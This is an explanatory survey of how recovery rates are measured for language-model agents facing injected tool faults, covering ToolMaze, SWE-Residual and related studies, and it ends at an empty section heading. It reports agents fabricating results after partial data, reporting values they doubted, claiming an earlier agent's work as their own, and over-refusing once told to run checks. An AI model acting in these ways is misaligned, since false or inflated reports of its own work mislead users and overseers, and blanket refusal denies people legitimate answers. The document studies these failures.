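# Reported recovery rates of language-model agents under injected faults

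## What a recovery rate counts

A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, or by operating a computer directly, and reading the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customer requests, fill in web forms and move records between business systems. In these settings, servers go down, web pages change layout and databases return outdated prices. To find out how agents cope, researchers break something on purpose and count how often the agent still reaches the correct outcome. Published recovery rates range from zero to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts as a recovery and which runs it includes in the denominator.

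### An agent at work

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes how the harness calls the model in a loop. Each time, the model's output names a tool and its inputs, the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces an answer instead of another tool call. Developers often add scaffolds to the harness, such as a rule for retrying failed calls or a second model that reviews the first one's work. Some researchers use "scaffold" to mean the harness itself.

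A run's trajectory is the full, ordered record of its reasoning, actions and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a trajectory can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

Suppose a user wants the price of ten Apple shares in euros, emailed to an accountant. The agent calls a stock-quote tool twice and gets the same "404, tool not found" error each time. It then calls a second quote service from its tool list, receives a price in dollars, passes it to a currency converter and sends the email. Two of the five calls failed, but the accountant still received the price. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, recorded a run much like this, in which a quote tool failed permanently and the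 agent completed the task through another source. A different model, given the same task and error, gave up without trying any other tool.

### Faults

Fault injection means introducing a controlled error into a run to see what the agent does next. Engineers tested computers and web services this way long before there were agents. Iannillo's version puts a thin layer between the model and its tools. The layer can refuse a call, delay it, leave it hanging forever, or replace the true answer with a wrong one, without any change to the agent's prompts or the tools' code. The injection point is the step at which the error enters. A clean run is a run of the same task by the same agent with no fault.

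An explicit fault shows the agent an error message, while a silent fault produces a result that looks normal but is wrong. Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault disappears on retry, while a permanent fault lasts for the rest of the run.

Zhu and colleagues test all four combinations of explicit or silent and transient or permanent faults. Their explicit transient faults include the web errors 503 (service temporarily unavailable) and 429 (too many requests), and their explicit permanent faults include 404 (not found) and 410 (removed for good). Their silent faults include returning Tokyo's weather for a question about Beijing, or a record whose last update predates its creation. They require every silent error to be detectable by common sense, without looking anything up. Not every study requires this, and a subtly wrong number that nothing in the run contradicts is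 a much harder test.

The right response to a fault depends partly on whether it is transient or permanent, because retrying clears only transient faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines each fault partly by whether a retry can succeed, as it can after a temporary rate limit but not after an account suspension. Iannillo injects only permanent faults, although he notes that most real incidents are transient, so his results provide little evidence of how well agents retry.

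### What counts as recovery

The simplest definition of recovery is that the agent finishes the task despite the fault. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of tasks that agents pass with working tools and with failing ones, using the original benchmarks' checkers. This measure takes little effort and is easy to understand, but a run can pass the checker with the damage still in place. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) took errors that agents had made by themselves in earlier attempts, restored each run to the point just after the error, and let other agents continue from there. In AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated personal apps, 84 of these continuations passed the task check, but 40 of them left the original error uncorrected, in some cases a duplicate payment.

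A second approach checks whether the agent restored a correct state. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-use agents, which click and type as a person would, and defines recovery as a return to an earlier good state. A matching screenshot is weak evidence of this, because a hidden settings file may have changed. The researchers therefore take a successful run, let the agent try to return to a point in the middle of it, and then replay the run's remaining clicks. If those clicks still finish the task and the screen also matches, the agent counts as recovered.

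Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, instead compares the environment at the end of a faulted run with that at the end of the same model's clean run, and counts the faulted run as recovered only if every recorded field matches. An agent that reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user still counts as recovered, since it changed nothing in the environment.

Checking only the final state can also miss what happened on the way. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $1,200 subscription renewal. The payment service takes the money, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, and the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* therefore checks the end state and also searches the history of effects for duplicates and omissions.

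Zhu and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it retries a transient fault, takes another route, or sensibly stops when the task has become unsolvable, whether or not it finishes the task. With explicit transient faults and a prompt that warned of tool failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 90.6% of the runs where it encountered the fault but finished only 75.5% of the tasks. It finished about 76% in runs without injected faults, so most of its failures to finish probably had little to do with the fault.

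Recovery rates differ in whether they count correct stopping as a success. Chen and colleagues divide their episodes into those where retrying can work, those where the agent must switch to an equivalent tool, and those where every route is blocked and the agent should stop and hand the problem to someone else. The benchmarks' own checkers don't count correct stopping as a success, so they leave the fully blocked episodes out of their final scores and use them only in training. Zhu and colleagues do count it. In one of their tasks, a date-conversion tool failed permanently and had no substitute. They marked one model right for stopping and another wrong for continuing to call later tools. A rate based on finishing the task would give both models zero.

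Dokme and colleagues define recovery most strictly: the agent must fix the error, damage nothing else, finish the task and, where there is a user, tell that user about the error and make no false claims. With guidance on how to repair each error, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the errors in a set of customer-service tasks but completely recovered in none of them. Either 26% or 0% could appear in a summary as the model's recovery rate.

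### Which runs to count

A recovery rate depends on its denominator. In an invented example, an agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once in a clean run and once with a fault. It solves 80 tasks in the clean runs and 44 with the fault, including 40 that it also solved in the clean runs.

| | Solved with the fault | Not solved with the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the clean run | 40 | 40 | 80 |
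| Not solved in the clean run | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

If recovery means finishing the task, the recovery rate is 44 out of 100, or 44%. The conditional recovery rate, which includes only tasks that the agent completes in a clean run, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. The fault gap is the clean success rate minus the faulted success rate, which is 80% minus 44%, or 36 percentage points.

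Sah and colleagues write the two rates as formulas. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ in the clean run and 0 otherwise, and let $F_i$ be the same for the faulted run. Over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum F_i}{N}, \qquad \text{conditional recovery rate} = \frac{\sum C_i F_i}{\sum C_i}.$$

The plain rate is a weighted average that mixes skill at the task with skill at surviving the fault. In the example, the agent solved 50% of the 80 tasks it could do in clean runs and 20% of the 20 it could not, for a total of 44 out of 100. Another agent that solved the same 44 tasks with and without the fault would also have a plain rate of 44%, but its conditional rate would be 100% and its fault gap zero. The choice of rate also matters in real data. *UndoBench* gives a plain rate of 39% and a conditional rate of 47% for the same runs.

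The conditional rate is a weak basis for comparing agents because its denominator depends on which tasks each agent solves in clean runs. Suppose a weak agent solves only the 20 easiest tasks in clean runs and still solves 14 of them under the fault. Its conditional rate is 70%, well above the first agent's 50%, but on a much easier set of tasks. The rate is undefined when an agent solves no tasks in clean runs. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping every assigned run in its main comparison. *SSCBench* (2026) runs a faulted task only if the agent has first solved the clean version. That is a reasonable choice for studying how an agent comes to rely on a false fact, but a poor one for ranking agents.

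In some runs the agent never encounters the fault, usually because it never calls the broken tool. Suppose the fault reached only 90 of the 100 runs. If the agent solved 8 of the other 10, in line with its clean rate, then 36 of its 44 successes came from runs that met the fault, and the recovery rate over those runs is 36 out of 90, or 40%. If it failed all 10, perhaps because it gave up before calling any tool, then all 44 successes came from runs that met the fault, and the rate is 44 out of 90, or 49%. Dropping the unfaulted runs can therefore raise or lower the rate from 44%.

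*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which tests agents that reach their tools through a common connection standard, had this problem. Of its 450 runs, 55 received no fault. The faults cut the task-completion score by 60% with those runs included and by 67% without them. The 55 were not a random sample, since 29 of them contained no tool call. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,536 planned fault runs for the same reason, and the fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of its runs.

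Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent picks first fails. Where that is impossible, it is probably best to report both figures, as *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) does by separating results for all tasks from results for runs that the fault reached. Dividing by all runs shows the overall effect of a given schedule of faults, while counting only the runs that met the fault shows how agents respond to it. In the second case, though, the agents' own behaviour determines which runs are counted.

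Unfixable errors also lower the rate. Dokme and colleagues proved from the environments' code that no available action could correct 15 of their 129 errors, and they divide by all scheduled runs, so even a perfect agent would score below 100%.

### Why clean runs need repeating

An agent can solve a task in one clean run and fail it in the next, although the invented example treats "solved in a clean run" as a fixed fact about a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 trajectories in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Results still varied at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their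 text and then followed different strategies. This variation can affect a large share of the tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times, 15 of its 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

This biases the conditional rate. Suppose that, of the 100 tasks in the example, the agent always solves 60 and solves each of the other 40 half the time. Its first clean run solves the 60 plus about 20 others, which gives the 80 in the example. If it runs those 80 again without a fault, it solves the 60 and about 10 of the 20, or about 70 in total. So about 10 of the 40 "failures to recover" would have happened anyway. The fair comparison is between the 40 successes with faults and the 70 without, which gives 57% instead of the conditional rate of 50%.

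In general, if the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and runs are independent, the share of its clean successes that it can expect to repeat is

$$\frac{\sum p_i^2}{\sum p_i},$$

which is below 1 whenever any task is neither certain nor hopeless. The same variation can account for the four tasks that the agent solved only with the fault. The fault need not have helped; the agent may simply have had better luck the second time.

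The fault gap does not have this bias because it compares averages over all tasks instead of selecting the lucky ones, but it is still noisy. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point difference and about 36 to detect a 1-point difference. A 36-point gap will show up in almost any design, but a 3-point gap from single runs may be noise. Many fault studies also use far fewer than 500 tasks, and Kraishan's has 24.

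Researchers account for variation between runs in different ways. Kraishan measured how often two clean runs of the same model and task end in the same state, which was 63% of the time, and judges each fault against that figure rather than 100%. Bang and colleagues replay each recorded sequence of actions several times and keep only the sequences that succeed on every replay. This removes randomness in the computer environment, but not in the model. The most direct remedy is to run each task more times. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which corrupts two bits in one of the model's internal weights, uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs for each of 218 tasks. This gives each task a clean success rate and a faulted one, so researchers don't have to judge from a single attempt whether the agent can do it.

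## Tool failures that show an error and tool failures that look normal

Zhu and colleagues injected explicit and silent faults into the same tasks in their ToolMaze benchmark. The agents handled explicit faults far better, though the size of the difference depended on whether the fault cleared on a retry.

### How ToolMaze works

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Some fetch information, some transform it, and some take an action such as booking a flight. Each tool looks up its answers in a fixed table, so the same call gives the same result in every run.

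Zhu and colleagues start each task as a graph in which each node is a tool call and an arrow means that one call needs another's output. A language model assembles the graph, and the researchers list every valid route through it. A model then turns the graph into a request that a user might type. Another model tries to rebuild the graph from the request alone, and the researchers keep the task only if the two graphs match. Because they know every correct route before any agent starts, they can tell a valid detour from a skipped step.

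The graphs come in four levels, with 100 tasks in each.

| Level | Structure | Average calls per route | Average valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A straight chain with no substitutes | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute: another tool, or a few tools that do the same job together | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | A stretch of several calls has a substitute stretch made of different tools | 6.7 | 2 |
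| C4 | A longer task with several such forks | 11.0 | 6 |

Every task runs once without a fault and once under each of the four kinds of fault, so the 400 base tasks become 2,000 instances. The researchers set the error message or false result for each task in advance, and every model gets the same one. At level C4 each fork can have its own fault, so a run may include more than one.

A language model wrote the silent faults, following instructions to corrupt the values that later steps depend on. The instructions' examples include a price of −$50, a total of ten for a list of two items, and a completed payment with no transaction number.

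Recovery here means a retry, a switch to a substitute or a justified stop. The recovery rate includes only runs that encountered the fault. Zhu and colleagues also report task success over all runs, counting a stop as a success when a permanent fault has made a C1 task unsolvable.

The test covered nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and allowed each up to 25 steps per task. Each model attempted the faulted tasks twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that warned of tool failures.

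### Recovery by type of fault

With the failure-aware prompt, the nine models recovered on average at these rates:

| | Explicit | Silent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.44% | 27.69% | 53.75 |
| Permanent | 38.12% | 17.58% | 20.54 |

Zhu and colleagues report the rates for explicit failures and how much lower the rates for silent failures are. The silent rates are therefore 81.44 − 53.75 = 27.69 and 38.12 − 20.54 = 17.58.

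The paper's abstract gives the drop in recovery under silent faults as "around 37%". This figure is in percentage points, as it is the mean of the two differences, (53.75 + 20.54) / 2 = 37.15. The proportional drop is larger. Agents recovered from silent transient faults about a third as often as from explicit ones, and from silent permanent faults a little under half as often as from explicit ones.

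Recovery from explicit permanent errors was already low, which left less room for it to fall, so the smaller difference for permanent faults doesn't mean that agents are better at spotting them. Retrying can't fix a permanent error, so the agent has to find a substitute and fit it into the rest of the task, or recognise that there is none and stop.

Models also varied widely around these averages. Given identical false results, MiniMax-M2.7 recovered from 9.9% of silent transient faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 55.0%. Among the open-weight models, recovery rose with model size, but much more slowly than success in runs without injected faults.

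Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest clean success rate of the nine. Its full results, in percent, are as follows:

| | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, standard prompt | 77.00 | 49.00 | 27.00 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| Task success, failure-aware prompt | 76.25 | 75.50 | 39.50 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Recovery, standard prompt | – | 59.68 | 27.68 | 5.08 | 7.08 |
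| Recovery, failure-aware prompt | – | 90.61 | 38.94 | 29.99 | 26.63 |

With the standard prompt, the fault gap is 28 points for explicit transient errors, 50 for explicit permanent errors and about 71 for silent faults of either kind. Claude did no better on silent transient faults than on silent permanent ones, even though a single retry would have cleared the transient ones. An agent retries only when it suspects a fault, so it makes no difference whether an unnoticed fault is transient or permanent.

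### What the warning changed

The failure-aware prompt cut Claude's gap for explicit transient errors from 28 points to less than one, but left gaps of about 37 points for explicit permanent errors and about 50 for silent faults. Averaged over the four faults, Claude's task success rose from 21.9% to 42.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 26.4% to 46.3%. MiniMax-M2.7's rose only from 19.0% to 21.9%.

Some of this gain probably has little to do with noticing faults. The standard prompt requires agents to complete every part of the request and never mentions stopping. The failure-aware prompt instructs them to check that returned data is coherent and usable, but also to stop and report the problem if no tool can do a required step. In a C1 chain with a permanent fault, stopping is the correct answer. On those tasks, Gemini's success rose from 9% to 60% with explicit errors and from 5% to 54% with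 silent ones. Claude's rose only from 6% to 21% with explicit errors and from 3% to 12% with silent ones. Gemini may have detected many of these faults under the standard prompt too, but continued because it was instructed to complete the request.

ToolMaze added the warning to the prompt only in faulted runs, so it can't show whether a warning makes agents reject good data. This matters a great deal when most tool results are correct.

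### Why one substitute helps most

Recovery is highest at C2, where one step has a substitute, even though the tasks are simplest at C1. With the failure-aware prompt, Claude recovered from 25.8% of explicit permanent errors at C1, 61.1% at C2, 35.0% at C3 and 33.9% at C4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rates were 44.8%, 72.6%, 41.0% and 33.2%.

In a C1 chain, a single tool failure makes the task impossible to complete, but many agents keep going when they should stop. At C2, the agent can usually switch to another tool and continue from the same point. At C3, it has to replace a whole sequence of calls. At C4, it must do this in a longer task with more branches, and the additional routes help only if the agent can find its way through them.

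The peak at C2 disappears when a plain retry is enough. Claude recovered from 92.6% of explicit transient errors at C1 and 90.3% at C2.

Claude recovered from 8.4% of silent transient faults at C1 and 52.1% at C2. This gap is harder to explain, because a retry clears these faults at every level, so an agent that has spotted the false value should have little need for a substitute tool. Agents at C2 may often call the second tool as a cross-check or out of habit, and find the true value that way. The faults also fall on different tools at the two levels, and the ones at C2 may be easier to spot.

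### Smaller studies

The split between visible and hidden faults also appears in much smaller experiments, although their exact rates deserve less weight. Chen, Gu and colleagues (*OrchestraBench*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the result of the one before. They wrote one of five faults into the prompt, ran each fault 30 times, and counted a run as recovered if the final answer was right.

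| Fault | Arithmetic wording | Loan-approval wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself. This counts as a recovery, but it works only if the agent can do the tool's job, and few agents could do that for a flight search. The second column comes from the same calculation, presented as a loan application that passes through four office roles. The change in wording alone lowered recovery from tool errors by 30 points, though it barely changed the order of the faults. The 30% for ambiguous instructions is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 47%.

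The zeros are partly a product of the design. Each step uses the previous step's result, so a corrupted value ruins the final answer unless the agent replaces it. In a follow-up test, Chen, Gu and colleagues allowed the agent to correct anomalies. It recovered in 67% of runs with hidden faults when they also supplied the trusted value from before the fault, and in 8% when they did not.

*ReliabilityBench* tests two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on short office and shopping tasks. Agents that alternate reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and agents that also reflect on their failures and try again recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). These figures count only explicit errors, such as timeouts and rate limits. They exclude truncated responses, which can also cause a run to fail.

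In a separate comparison of single fault types, agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. The author concludes that rate limits do the most damage. With 80 runs per type, though, these are 79, 78 and 75 passes, a difference small enough to be chance. All three rates are high because many runs probably met no fault. If each call fails 15–20% of the time and a run makes about four calls, between 41% and 52% of runs will have no faults.

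Partial data may be more dangerous than those pass rates suggest. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents on real files, databases and shells and grades their answers against the truth. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of faulted runs and confidently stated a result they had never obtained in 6–26%. They made up results most often when a fault returned part of the data, in up to 38% of runs. When a tool denied the request outright, they mostly admitted failure.

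*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) compared visible and hidden faults across five agent set-ups, using ten scenarios for each type of fault. A pass usually means that the agent admitted the problem, whether or not it finished the task. Together, the five agents passed 184 of 200 tests with visible faults (timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and changed field names) and 95 of 200 with hidden faults (outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data).

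In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year beside it. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its passes on outdated data went from 4 to 3, since a retry returns the same old figure.

The fault can also be in the model itself, as with the corrupted weights in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*. One common result is a malformed tool call. Runs that contained one still completed the user's task 24.4% of the time with Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% with Granite 4.1-30B. Some agents saw that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others found the mistake by comparing the call with the tool's specification.

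These rates are far below ToolMaze's 81% for explicit transient errors, perhaps because the damaged weight stays in place and the same faulty model has to make the repair. The other common result is a "token storm", in which the model repeats one fragment of text until it reaches its output limit. No run recovered from one, because the output contains no valid action and the harness ends the run. A harness that restarted the turn might produce a different recovery rate.

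### Over-trust or invisible faults

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop under silent faults to over-trust in tool results. That explanation works only if the agent could have discovered that a value was false, either from the value itself or from something it could look up.

Most of ToolMaze's silent faults could be detected from the tools' results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a simple program that learns from clean runs what each tool's results normally look like, for example that a price is always positive. On C3 and C4 tasks, it flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.4% of clean results. If agents never caught the faults this program missed, but handled the others as well as they handle explicit transient errors, they would recover from about 0.796 × 81.44 = 65% of silent transient faults. The actual rate was 28%. On this rough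 estimate, undetectable faults explain at most 17 points of the 54-point gap in recovery between explicit and silent transient faults. The program did have an advantage over the agents, because it had learned from normal results they had not seen.

Spotting a fault is also not enough to recover from it. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran four models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 80 of these harder tasks, and they finished 10.9%. When the program's warnings included a list of substitute tools, the models finished 28.1%. In a separate control, a warning without the list did no better than no warning. So agents fail some of these tasks because they don't know which tool to use instead, as with explicit permanent errors.

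In other runs the agent notices the problem and continues anyway. ToolMaze also tested the date-conversion task with corrupted data in place of an error message, and one model recognised the corruption but still called the next tool. Kraishan's agents treated a silent fault as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% for explicit errors and 26.8% when nothing was wrong. Agents therefore noticed faults much more often than ToolMaze's recovery rates alone would suggest.

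*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of over-trust, using questions that a model answers correctly without tools. When given a corrupted result, agents adopted it on 56.4% of these questions if it came from a search tool, 33.5% if it came from a code executor and 26.8% if it came from another agent. Variation between runs might explain some wrong answers, but it is unlikely to produce the exact answer the researchers planted. Across all questions, agents adopted even unrelated answers and wildly wrong numbers in 12.6% of search runs and about a quarter of runs with the other two tools.

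A fault can also be invisible in the result but easy to check. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool attaches a plausible amount to the wrong store, but the agent can open the source table, which still has the right pairing. The study also warns that if the corruption happens only once, any second call returns clean data, so an agent can recover without doubting the first result. The same must be true of ToolMaze's silent transient faults, so their 28% recovery rate may overstate how often agents detect them.

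*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies faults that are not visible in the response. Its agents count the records in a catalogue that match several conditions. The faulty service might ignore one condition and return a normal-looking number that is too high. Repeating the query gives the same number, so catching the error requires different queries. In a catalogue of 400 records, the number of red items plus the number of items that aren't red must be 400. If the service ignores the colour filter, both queries return 400 and the sum is 800.

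Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulted runs. With advice from a second model acting as judge, but without the extra queries, the counts were still wrong in 71.7%. These failures provide little evidence about over-trust in the response itself, although the agents could have sent the extra queries themselves.

When the judge had the query results, it flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs. In 77.4% of all the runs it flagged, the agent reported the flagged number anyway. The agents' stated confidence was 1.00 in clean runs but 0.43 after an automatic warning, so they had registered the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. "Over-trust" is a poor name for this behaviour, since the agents doubted the number but reported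 it because the question asked for one.

Newer models made the same mistake. With no help, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, more than the average of the seven open models. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models started refusing to answer almost everything. A high recovery rate from silent faults is hard to interpret without the accuracy on fault-free runs under the same instructions.

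ToolMaze's silent faults were probably easier to see than most real ones. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research services. Eleven answered at least one request as if nothing were wrong, in one case with a count 691 times too large. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program, which caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent faults, caught about 46% of faults modelled on real production incidents. It caught 83% of those that broke a rule about structured values, such as a number or a category, but only 22% of those buried in plausible text. Agents finished about two thirds of these tasks despite the fault. In roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace the corrupted value, it spread into the agent's later work, and about two thirds of those runs still passed the task check.

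## Coding agents that start from faulty work

Code that an earlier agent left behind can be a silent fault too. It runs, the earlier agent declared it finished, and nothing in it shows which part is wrong or missing. Agents inherit such code in ordinary use, for example when a user opens a new session on supposedly finished work, or when one agent in a team builds on another's work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents complete the task when they start from such code.

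### Collecting the faulty states

In most coding benchmarks, an agent receives a request and a starting state, which is either a code repository (a project's files with their history) or a whole machine. The run ends when the agent reports that it is done, and hidden tests then determine whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues built on two such benchmarks. DeepSWE has 113 long engineering tasks in code repositories. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks at a machine's command line, where an agent may install software and start programs as well as edit files.

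The researchers first had three inexpensive open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3, attempt the tasks from the original state, with up to eight hours per run. They kept a run only if the agent declared the task complete, the hidden tests still failed, and the agent had made lasting changes. They dropped runs that ended in a crash or a network failure. Two reviewers then independently checked that each remaining attempt was a coherent try at the request and that the hidden tests matched the request. Without the second check, some states would fail only because the tests covered something that wasn't in the request.

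Next, the researchers rebuilt each state and ran the hidden tests on it again. For DeepSWE, they applied the earlier agent's changes to the original code but did not commit them, so they are visible in the version-control system as uncommitted changes. For Terminal-Bench, they replayed the earlier agent's commands on a fresh machine and saved the result, including any programs still running. Of the 207 candidates that passed human review, 198 remained after this step, 165 from DeepSWE and 33 from Terminal-Bench, covering 111 tasks.

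The earlier agents' median attempt on DeepSWE took 134 steps, and the median state adds 1,164 lines and passes 98.4% of the hidden tests. That percentage overstates their progress, because many of the hidden tests check existing behaviour and passed before the agents started. Still, just over half of the DeepSWE states fail only one to three tests.

The agent under test receives the original request and the faulty state. It gets no test results or log of the earlier attempt and isn't told that there was one, though it may find notes or other traces the first agent left. The same agent also attempts the task from the original state, with the same prompt, harness and budget, so the starting state is the only difference between the two runs. Recovery means passing all the hidden tests.

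### Results for five agents

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with each task counted equally however many faulty states it has. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, faulty | Gap | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, faulty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 71.4 | 36.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 | 20.6 |
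| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 | 42.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

All five agents did much worse from the faulty start. The fault gap was 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. It appeared with work from each of the three earlier models. The Terminal-Bench figures are based on only 21 tasks, so each task accounts for almost 5 points.

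The ranking on DeepSWE also changed. Gemini and GLM were first and second from a clean start but third and fourth from a faulty one, while Qwen went from last to second. With 90 tasks and one clean run per task, the standard error of the difference between two agents is roughly 6 or 7 points, by a simple calculation that treats runs as independent. Some of the gaps could therefore easily be chance, such as the three points between GPT-6 Sol and Qwen from the faulty start. The reversal between GLM and Qwen is less likely to be chance, since GLM led by 17.8 points from the clean start and trailed by 15.2 from the faulty one.

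For three of the agents, Li and colleagues also calculated a conditional recovery rate, the share of tasks solved from a clean start that the agent still solved when it inherited faulty work. On DeepSWE, this rate was 24.6% for Gemini, 36.6% for Qwen and 21.0% for GLM. These rates are somewhat too low, because some of the clean successes were luck.

The same figures help to explain Qwen's small gap. Its overall rate of 30.6% implies that it solved about 24% of the tasks it had *failed* from a clean start, compared with about 8% for Gemini. Qwen may vary more from run to run, or the inherited code may have helped it solve tasks that were too hard for it to do alone. Either way, a small fault gap doesn't show that an agent is good at finding errors in inherited work.

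### Acceptance bias

Li and colleagues saw a pattern in the failed runs that they call "acceptance bias", in which the agent decides what is left to do based on the earlier agent's work instead of checking that work against the request. They measured this on DeepSWE, where they had the result of every individual test and a reference solution for every task. The table below gives percentages. In it, "left-out files" are files that the reference solution changes and the earlier agent never touched.

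| Agent | Failed runs ending with exactly the same tests failing | Initially failing tests passed, clean start | Initially failing tests passed, faulty start | Runs changing a left-out file, clean start | Runs changing a left-out file, faulty start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9 | 87.3 | 23.4 | 40.5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76.8 | 88.4 | 27.5 | 43.5 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 88.2 | 77.6 | 14.4 | 45.7 | 8.1 |
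| GPT-6 Sol | 58.9 | 84.1 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 72.0 | 72.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 14.6 |

In most failed runs, the agent fixed none of the failing tests. The same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they wrote the code themselves, so lack of ability can't explain this. Every agent inspected the inherited changes in every run, and in 38% to 64% of runs it also opened a left-out file, usually without changing it. In failed runs, the agents kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines. All but GPT-6 Sol also took fewer steps than they did from a clean start.

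One run by Gemini shows the pattern clearly. The task, from the one-dump project, asks for an encryption package. In the inherited state 11 hidden tests fail, and Gemini passes all 11 when it starts from the original code. Starting from the faulty state, it looked through the inherited changes and ran the package's own tests, which all passed. It submitted after 43 steps without changing a file. Its closing message described the earlier agent's work as its own: "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference solution changes a file that the earlier agent never touched. Gemini changed that file in its clean run but not in this one. Qwen and GLM also failed from this state, with the same 11 tests still failing.

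The package's tests could have helped only if they covered the missing behaviour. An agent that writes incomplete code may well write tests that miss the same behaviour, so a second agent that relies on them would repeat the first one's misunderstanding of the request.

No agent ever discarded the inherited changes and started over, although all of them could have. This may be because uncommitted edits in a repository normally belong to the user, and an assistant shouldn't discard them without asking. That doesn't explain the left-out files, since adding the missing code to an untouched file removes nobody's work. Nor do agents always leave code alone when it looks finished. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the reported bug is already fixed, and agents often make unnecessary changes.

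In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6 Sol identified the defect in the inherited code and tried to repair it. Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6 Sol still scored 32 points below its clean performance, so identifying defects led to only partial recovery.

For three of the agents, runs that kept more than the agent's median share of the inherited lines succeeded 14 to 23 percentage points less often than runs that kept less. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that accepting more of the inherited code makes success less likely. Part of the link is built into the setup, though, because every inherited state fails, so an agent that changes nothing cannot succeed.

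### Recovery-Bench and the 2025 picture

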